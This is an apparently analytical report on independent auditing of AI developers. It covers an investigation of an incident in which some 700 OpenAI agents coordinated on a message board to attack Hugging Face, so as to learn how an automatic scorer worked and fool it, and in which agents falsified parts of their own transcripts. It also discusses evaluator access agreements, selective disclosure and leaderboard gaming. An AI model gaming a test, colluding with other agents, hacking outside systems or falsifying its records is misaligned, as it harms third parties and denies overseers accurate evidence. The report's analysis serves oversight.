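The investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered a much narrower subject in more detail. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a two-day visit and seven questions. The investigators were to find out which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

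A day earlier, METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of them: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI's customers might care most about the excluded topics, because answers could help show whether something similar could happen again.

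When the investigators arrived, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents at work and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. After they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

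During a second visit, the investigators checked how much of the relevant activity they had seen. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

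OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues back a third time and supplied the transcript of every agent that a simple search linked to the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of another 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. With one miss in 100, an auditor can be about 95% confident that the true share of missing authors is below 5%. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity.

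Other auditors could use this method whenever two systems have recorded the same events. In this case OpenAI supplied both records, so the test could expose an incomplete selection but might not have worked if the company had altered both records.

The third visit also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only then that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The visit might easily not have happened. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. Nine days later it offered a more complete set after all.

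The investigators could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing the model's instructions to see whether it would behave the same way. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.

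Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The AI agents that did most of the reading used about $400,000 worth of tokens, or roughly $22,000 per person-day on site. OpenAI supplied the tokens free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, so the investigators depended on OpenAI for how fast they could examine its evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators described what they had removed where the two sides could agree on wording. They also changed the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and they acknowledge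 that this affected how they drafted and redacted it, but they stand by their conclusions.

### What the outside investigation added

OpenAI had revealed that the message board existed in a talk on 5 August. The investigators added that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents could already produce the test answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected a common explanation, given in an earlier article in The Decoder, that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions. A developer that believed that explanation might respond by hiding the answers better, which would not have removed the motive to fool the scorer.

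In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared the outside report with the one OpenAI published the same day. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. But it left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and all the messages its own staff had shown at the August talk.

The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it. OpenAI says the investigators' assessment informed its own analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The outside report is strong evidence about how the agents behaved and reasoned during one week, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its own failures or show that the repairs work.

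### What METR wants developers to provide

METR has asked developers for more than it got in the Hugging Face case. It wants auditors to be able to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and say where the developer limited their access or redacted their findings. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that auditors running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the code that trains the models and the tools that simulate their tasks.

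METR would use this access to study misbehaviour inside the company, including whether training might hide evidence of something worse; whether internal agents could get away with serious harm; and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. For each of these, the auditor would need to see ordinary operations over time, because a developer asked to hand over "everything relevant" may not know what is relevant. For example, staff found OpenAI's first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, but the search missed most of the activity.

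### Anthropic's exceptions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. The companies then had to negotiate contracts to carry out these promises. Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

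Under the agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes a rule that Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Architecture details are excluded because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but according to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

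The METR team works in isolation under binding secrecy agreements. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but lets few people outside the team check its reasoning before publication.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This arrangement is stronger than the redaction statement in the Frontier Risk Report, because METR can object to a redaction even if it doesn't affect METR's conclusions.

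Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only organisation in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest, reviews only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

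### OpenAI's permissions

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to a list quoted by ITPro, assessors' access may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Each organisation gets the items that it and OpenAI consider necessary for an agreed task.

A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results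 about models that OpenAI only uses internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI controls the assessors' contact with its staff much more tightly than Anthropic does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report a problem to the assessors without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages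 on Slack.

Assessors also face restrictions on how they can use the answers. If an approved researcher tells Apollo Research that OpenAI skipped a planned test, Apollo Research can't publish this unless it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken remarks, but some of the most useful things that employees know may not appear in any document.

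The main criticism is that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors can find. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams and the employees they speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

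OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it designed the rules with the assessors' input to balance access against security and confidentiality. The security concern is legitimate, since assessors may later work for OpenAI's rivals. METR's task is narrow, but it can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run, and it might learn more from studying one run closely than from a hurried survey of the whole company.

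The two companies' rules differ most for problems that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's employees may share anything outside the listed exceptions, so a METR evaluator might hear about a failed safeguard in casual conversation. At OpenAI, somebody usually has to decide beforehand that a document or a person is relevant. Anthropic's rule is better for finding such problems, provided that its employees feel free to talk.

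OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved since the summer. After the monitoring test that ended in August, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the company's redactions. They also had not verified that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found. Apollo Research, by contrast, will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. However, OpenAI can request delays in publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

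### Three dismissals

In October 2026, between the September pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job.

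Balesni, quoted by thezvi, recalled watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Korbak responded to the November announcement by calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. But whichever account is right, the dismissals give employees who aren't sure what counts as sensitive a strong reason to say less to assessors. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell assessors, and by letting assessors interview staff in private, as METR has proposed.

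### Whether access costs independence

Deeper access hasn't always come with less freedom to publish. At Anthropic, METR has the most access and can publish without approval, while SecureBio has far less access and needs approval. The evaluators who tested OpenAI's monitoring saw internal code but could publish very little. Access and publication rights are separate parts of a contract, and an auditor can negotiate for both.

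METR softened some of its decisions in the Frontier Risk Report because it needed the companies to cooperate again, even though it had no staff permanently inside them and took no fees. Auditors who work remotely would face the same pressure, though embedded auditors have more to lose if the relationship goes bad.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that cooperating with a developer can give auditors more evidence. The investigators could see roughly 30% of the agents' activity at first, and over 90% after OpenAI invited them back. If they had published after the first visit and fallen out with OpenAI over the draft, they would have kept their independence but missed most of the evidence. Readers can't see the private drafts, so it is harder to tell what the investigators gave up in return.

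Readers can partly allow for this pressure by giving extra weight to the criticisms that appear and less weight to a lack of criticism, especially on subjects the contract excluded. An auditor that wants to stay on good terms with a developer is more likely to leave out a criticism than to invent one.

Embedded assessors would be better protected if developers had to announce any early end to an assessment. For example, if OpenAI ended Apollo Research's assessment after two months, readers should learn that it had stopped, even if they could not learn why.

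## Selective disclosure: what auditors can infer from evidence withheld

A developer can curate its evidence at two points, choosing which true results others see. Before the audit, it might test a safeguard ten times and hand over only the best result, which misleads the auditor and everyone who trusts the auditor. After the audit, it might cut passages from the report, publish a flattering summary, or release one report out of three, which misleads the public but not the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

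An auditor needs to know what other results exist to correct for selection that happened before the audit. The public can correct for any selection afterwards only if it knows that an audit took place and what is missing from the report.

### The best of ten true results

Suppose a safeguard blocks 97% of dangerous requests, and the developer tests it with 100 random attacks. Luck will typically move the score by about 1.7 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the developer repeats the test ten times with fresh attacks and shows the auditor only the best score, there is an almost 90% chance that score will be 99% or higher. The score is genuine, so an auditor who checks the developer's arithmetic will find no mistake.

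When scores are normally distributed, the best of two equally noisy scores averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.2. (The safeguard's best score averages 99.3%, slightly less than the normal distribution would give, because no score can exceed 100%.) The first few repeats therefore bring most of the benefit, so a developer can gain from selection without a huge secret testing programme.

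All ten tests, with 1,000 attacks in total, would be excellent evidence. An auditor who sees only the best score can still make a reasonable correction by subtracting 1.5 standard deviations, if it knows there were ten tests. An auditor who doesn't know the number of tests can't choose a correction, because the right one is zero for a single test and 2.2 standard deviations for 50.

A developer can also select what to measure. If it tries 20 unrelated measures of safety, and each has a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one looks impressive is 64%.

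### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare the replies of two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Developers advertise these scores, and journalists and researchers follow them closely.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some developers could enter many unreleased versions of a model anonymously, look at the scores, and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta entered between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle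 images. The researchers found none from academic groups.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They started the study after noticing that voters saw Cohere's model less often than rival models. To measure the effect of private testing, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

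It is less clear how much a developer can gain by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

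LMArena also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. They were, since each margin was about 20 points either way, but a developer who publishes the best of many scores takes advantage of this random variation. If these were 95% margins, as is usual, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The organisers' figure of 11 points implies margins about half as wide. Even 11 points could move a model up a few places in a part of the ranking where four models are within 17 points of each other.

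The organisers argued that private testing helps developers find their best models, and this is partly true. Suppose real differences between versions and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten versions will then score about 22 points above average. About half of that is real improvement, and the rest is luck that fresh votes would remove. However, the real improvement is in pleasing the people who vote on this website. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on their leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters.

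Private entries also give developers more of the site's prompts to train on. Cohere's share of those prompts rose from 5.9% with one version entered to 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't be used to measure how much a model would gain on the leaderboard.

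The rules have since become stricter. If voters tested a model before its release, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the latest policy, Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the site had quietly stopped showing to voters, while it officially listed only 47 as retired.

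Arena has not adopted the most important proposed reforms, which were to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, withdraw any of them, and keep the scores private. In May 2025 Arena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public models.

The "preliminary" label deals with luck only if new votes outweigh the old ones. If the site adds 3,000 new votes to 3,000 selected ones, about half of the 11 points would remain. Arena could also show the number of private versions next to each score. Readers could then judge how much of the winner's lead might be luck, without Arena revealing any private scores.

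### Why customers may read silence as bad news

In the early 1980s, economists gave an optimistic account of what happens when sellers can hide information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they can infer that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to reveal the exact number, even without competitors or repeat customers.

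The same reasoning works for safeguards. Suppose their quality runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely, and that a developer earns more when customers think its quality is higher. If no developer publishes its results, customers assume the average, 0.5. Developers above 0.5 then gain by publishing. Once they do, customers know that those that haven't published are all below 0.5 and average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 publish too. The next average is 0.125, and so on until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that full disclosure is the only stable outcome under these assumptions.

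The assumptions are demanding. Disclosure must cost nothing, customers must know that the developer has evidence, and someone must be able to check it. An auditor can do the checking, but the developer might still falsify the records.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson who can withhold facts but not misstate them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". In his model, if the buyer has time for only some of the facts, the salesperson shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact shown.

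An auditor with one week at a developer is in a similar position. If the developer picks 20 of its 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, the auditor should assume that the other 980 look no better than the worst of the 20. But the auditor can reason this way only if it knows that there are 1,000. Milgrom mentioned the case where a buyer can't verify how many facts the seller has, but left it for later research. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews that research and describes its common conclusion as a failure of unravelling, meaning that sellers don't reveal everything when the amount of evidence is uncertain and they can't prove that they have none.

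### When disclosure is costly

Publishing a safety test can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed how such drawbacks to disclosure let companies hide bad results even from customers who know that the results exist.

Let c be the cost of disclosure, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and let T be the lowest result that a developer would publish. A developer with a result of T gets T − c if it publishes and T/2, the average of the hidden results, if it stays silent. These must be equal, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, developers hide the worst 20% of results, and if it costs 0.25, they hide the worst half. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

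A confidential audit helps by making disclosure cheaper. If showing the evidence to everyone costs a developer 0.2, and showing it to one auditor who publishes only a conclusion costs 0.05, the audit cuts the hidden share from 40% to 10%. This benefit is separate from the money customers save on their own investigations.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure through unravelling remains possible when disclosure is costly, provided the benefit of disclosing a result is never smaller than the cost. For example, if disclosing a result always costs a tenth of the quality it reveals, even a developer with a poor result gains by publishing it. For AI safeguards, disclosure may instead cost more when the result is worse, because a detailed report on a weak safeguard exposes more vulnerabilities. Developers with the worst results might then have the most convincing security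 reasons for withholding them.

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises a later result by Verrecchia that companies disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it hurts them more. Similarly, withholding an audit based on 10,000 attacks would hurt an AI developer more than withholding one based on 100.

Developers can also hide how old a result is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models sellers whose information is accurate but may be out of date. If certification costs anything, sellers with fresh information certify it, while those with stale information stay silent. Customers therefore have reason to be suspicious of an audit that omits its date or the version of the model.

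Developers as a group may prefer a rule that lets all of them stay silent. Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the average price in these models, because some companies gain what others lose. The companies would therefore save money by committing in advance never to disclose. Customers can still benefit from disclosure, because a hospital that knows which safeguard is better can buy that one.

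### When the developer may have no result

A developer may report no result because it never ran the test, and customers usually can't distinguish this from withholding a bad result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

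Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability q, a developer has a test result that shows its system's exact quality. Disclosure is free, but a developer without a result can't prove that it has none. Developers hide results below some threshold t.

Customers who see no result know that there are two possible reasons. With probability 1 − q, the developer has no result, and its quality averages 1/2. With probability q × t, it has a result below t, and its quality averages t/2. The average quality of a silent developer is therefore

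[(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t]

A developer with a result of exactly t must gain equally from publishing and from silence, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and then by two, and collecting the terms, gives

q × t² + 2(1 − q) × t − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

At q = 3/4, √(1 − q) is 1/2, so t = (1/2 − 1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. The table also shows how often a silent developer is hiding something.

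| Chance that the developer has a result | Results that it hides | Share of developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | Below 0.03 | 3% | 97% |
| 100% | None | Almost none | — |

Even a small chance that a developer has no test result lets developers who do have results hide many of the bad ones. When 99% of developers have a result, they still withhold the worst 9% of results. Near the bottom of the table, halving the range of withheld results requires cutting the chance that there was no test to about a quarter of its previous value.

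An auditor can remove this cover without seeing the result, by publicly confirming that the developer ran an agreed test on the model now on sale and obtained a valid score. Customers then know that a score exists, so q rises to 1 for that developer and silence becomes as damaging as in Grossman's example. Confirming that a test took place is much easier than judging whether its result is good enough, so even an auditor with limited expertise could do it.

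An auditor can safely infer a bad result from a missing score only if the test is known to have produced a valid result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell the bad results from the inconclusive ones. A developer could similarly hide a bad score by blaming a server failure. The auditor should therefore find out why a test failed and ask for a repeat.

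Smith suggests using Dye's model where disclosure costs little and outsiders don't know whether a company has results, as with some clinical trials. In AI, Dye's model probably fits unusual tests, such as whether a model used only inside the company would sabotage its work. Few people would believe that a large developer had never run a well-known benchmark, so a missing score more likely means a bad result or a high cost of disclosure.

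Real companies are sometimes more open than these models predict. According to Smith, managers often publish bad forecasts voluntarily, perhaps to build a reputation for honesty or to avoid lawsuits. But customers may not think about what silence means. If they assume that every silent developer is average, all developers below 0.5 have a reason to hide their results.

### The incentive not to test

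Developers have a reason to run tests because they can hide bad results. In the example with q = 3/4, customers value a silent developer at 1/3. A developer that runs a free test can get 5/9 on average by publishing any result above 1/3 and otherwise staying silent.

Now suppose that developers must publish every result and customers can see who has tested. A developer that can't predict its result can expect a valuation of 1/2 whether or not it runs the test, because customers value an untested developer at the average. It gains nothing from testing, so even a small cost will deter it. A bad result could also be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the developer knew of a danger. A rule against hiding results should therefore come with a requirement to run certain tests, or a right for an auditor to run them.

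Developers usually have some idea of how a test will go. Those who expect a good result will want to run it, so customers can reasonably be suspicious of those who refuse. But customers can draw this inference only if the test is affordable and they know about it.

A developer can also weaken a test instead of refusing it, for example by using too few attacks to show anything or by measuring only what it does well. *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2007) finds that because companies can measure some of their activities better than others, how they operate, what they disclose, and what information they collect are linked. If auditors count only blocked requests, for example, a developer might invest in its filter and neglect the harder question of what its agents do when unmonitored.

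### Scoring a developer that refuses access

An auditor that rates several developers has to decide how to rate one that refuses to show its evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes two options in a post on the forum LessWrong. If the auditor gives its best guess, a developer whose safety is worse than the auditor would guess does better by refusing. If the auditor marks the developer down, outsiders can't take the rating at face value, and the developer can more easily dismiss the auditor as ignorant. His example is AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies. It initially gave Google a low security rating because Google had disclosed little about its security, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

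Dye's model shows why scoring silent developers at either the overall average or zero is inaccurate. Suppose that q = 3/4 and the auditor gives every silent developer the average, 0.5. Every developer with a result below 0.5 will refuse access, and the true average of the silent group will be only 0.35. If the auditor instead gives silent developers zero, every developer with a result will cooperate. Only those without a result will remain silent, and their true average is 0.5, so a score of zero is far too low.

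Only an estimate of 1/3 stays accurate after developers respond to it. This already penalizes silence, because the average developer would get 1/2. An auditor that accounts for why developers stay silent can therefore give its honest estimate and still discourage refusals somewhat. But developers with results below 1/3 would still hide them, and in practice nobody knows q well enough to calculate the right penalty.

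Publishing two ratings would be better than publishing one combined rating. One would be the auditor's best estimate of the developer's safety, and the other would describe how much access the developer gave the auditor. A hospital could then refuse to buy from any developer with a poor access rating without believing that its model is dangerous. Separate ratings would also let the auditor put pressure on developers without exaggerating the risk.

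A developer may reasonably refuse, for security reasons, to send out a list of attacks that beat its filter. The auditor can then offer to read the list at the developer's office. If the developer still refuses, security is a less convincing excuse, and the auditor can fairly lower the developer's rating for access.

### Audits that the public never sees

The calculation in Dye's model also applies after an audit is complete. Suppose three out of four developers have had a confidential audit and can choose whether to release the report. Half of all developers would then publish nothing. Half of those would be hiding a bad report, and the rest would have had no audit. The silent exit in METR's pilot gave companies this kind of cover.

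Announcing an audit before anyone knows the result would prevent the developer from hiding that it took place. The notice could name the auditor, the model, the subject and the expected date of the report. If no report appears, customers will know that one should exist. Arena's rule against stopping tests of public models works in a similar way. But if developers can refuse an audit without consequence, some may do so to avoid the announcement, so announcements are most useful where regulators or large customers already demand audits.

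Missing details are harder to judge than a missing report. Shlegeris distinguishes reports that include the facts behind their conclusions from those whose conclusions readers must take on trust because the facts are private. He calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", a provisional name that he doesn't mean as an insult. Where secrecy makes this practice unavoidable, the auditor can at least state which conclusions depend on omitted facts, and whether the developer or the auditor chose to omit them.

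### Planning tests, recording runs and choosing samples

Fixing a test in advance stops the developer from choosing the most favorable measure afterwards. Before anyone sees a result, the auditor and the developer would write down the model version, the number and type of attacks, what counts as a failure, and the report's publication date. For the 97% safeguard, a plan to run ten tests of 100 attacks and report the overall average would prevent selective reporting.

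A test plan doesn't help if the developer has already run the test privately on many versions and agrees to a public test of the one that did best. To prevent this, the auditor could draw new attacks after the developer has committed to a version. A version that was merely lucky on the earlier attacks would then have no advantage, but the auditor still couldn't tell whether the developer had tuned the model to this type of test.

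Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and change an audit's scope as new issues emerge. A rigid plan would prevent this, so the plan could cover only the main claims, and the auditor could label any later tests as additions. If the auditor then tries 20 more measures and one looks alarming, readers should know about the other 19.

With a register of all runs, the auditor would know how many results exist, which it needs to correct for being shown only the best of ten. The register should include aborted and inconclusive runs, with reasons. Arena is well placed to keep one because every private test takes place on its site. A developer that tests models on its own computers can leave runs out, so the auditor would have to compare the register with other records, such as logs of computer use. Developers also test many intermediate versions during training, and a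 list of thousands of them would be hard to use. The register could start with versions the developer considered releasing or using internally.

When there are too many records to read, the auditor should choose the sample. If 3% of an agent's transcripts show a serious problem, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one, while a developer choosing 100 could leave them all out. A random sample will usually miss rare problems, so the auditor should also search for suspicious words or actions. Both methods require access to all the records, which the Hugging Face investigators did not have.

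Clearly stating an audit's scope is the cheapest remedy, but it works only if people read the statement. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A report that covers three of ten important risks should also list the other seven. If the developer left them out, a customer can apply Milgrom's scepticism to them. The report should identify who excluded each risk, because a developer that refuses a security audit may have something to hide, while an auditor may have left security out because it has no experts in it.

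## Fabricated evidence and the methods for resisting it

An auditor who knows that a result is the best of ten true ones can correct for the selection, because all ten depend on how good the safeguard is. A fabricated result would look the same if the safeguard were useless, so an auditor can't learn anything about the safeguard from it, however careful the analysis.

Suppose half of all safeguards are sound. Sound ones always pass a certain test, and faulty ones pass it one time in ten by luck. If no developer fakes results, one pass raises the probability that a safeguard is sound from 50% to 91%, and three passes raise it to 99.9%. But if a fifth of the developers with faulty safeguards fake their results, one pass raises the probability only to 78%. Three passes raise it to 83%, and even a thousand leave it at about 83%. To raise it further, the auditor has to make faking less likely,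 for example by collecting evidence that the developer doesn't control.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The official instruments measured the cars' actual exhaust, but nobody could learn from the readings how the cars behaved on the road.

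Two official checks on cars already in use missed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes both programmes: carmakers ran one, and the EPA ran the other, testing a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The European Union relied more on government testing before sale and also missed the fraud.

The discovery was accidental. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, had seen growing evidence that European diesels polluted more on the road than in tests. American emissions limits were stricter than European ones. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a researcher at West Virginia University, the ICCT asked for bids in November 2012 to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible.

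In the spring of 2013, the university's team tested a BMW X5, a Volkswagen Passat and a Volkswagen Jetta in the laboratory and on the road. Daniel Carder, who led the team, told DW that nobody had reported on-road emissions from light diesel vehicles in the United States before. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads for the Volkswagens' results.

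The team delivered its report in May 2014. Volkswagen at first blamed the emissions on a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air regulator, CARB, credits the outside researchers with raising the question. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The company later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

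Three cars were enough because the gap was very large. Road test results vary with traffic and weather, so three cars could not have exposed an excess of 10%. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone could get a Passat and drive it. Outsiders can test a public AI model in the same way, but not a model that a developer uses only internally. The road tests showed that the cars polluted too much, but not why. Getting the explanation required regulators with legal powers and took more than two years from the first tests.

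Governments in Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test emissions in real driving.

### False evidence about AI systems

An AI audit can mislead in the same way if the auditor tests a different system from the one customers use. This may happen innocently, since developers often update their models and change the filters and instructions around them. A dishonest developer could also answer an auditor's queries from a different system, or with replies to other queries, as in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

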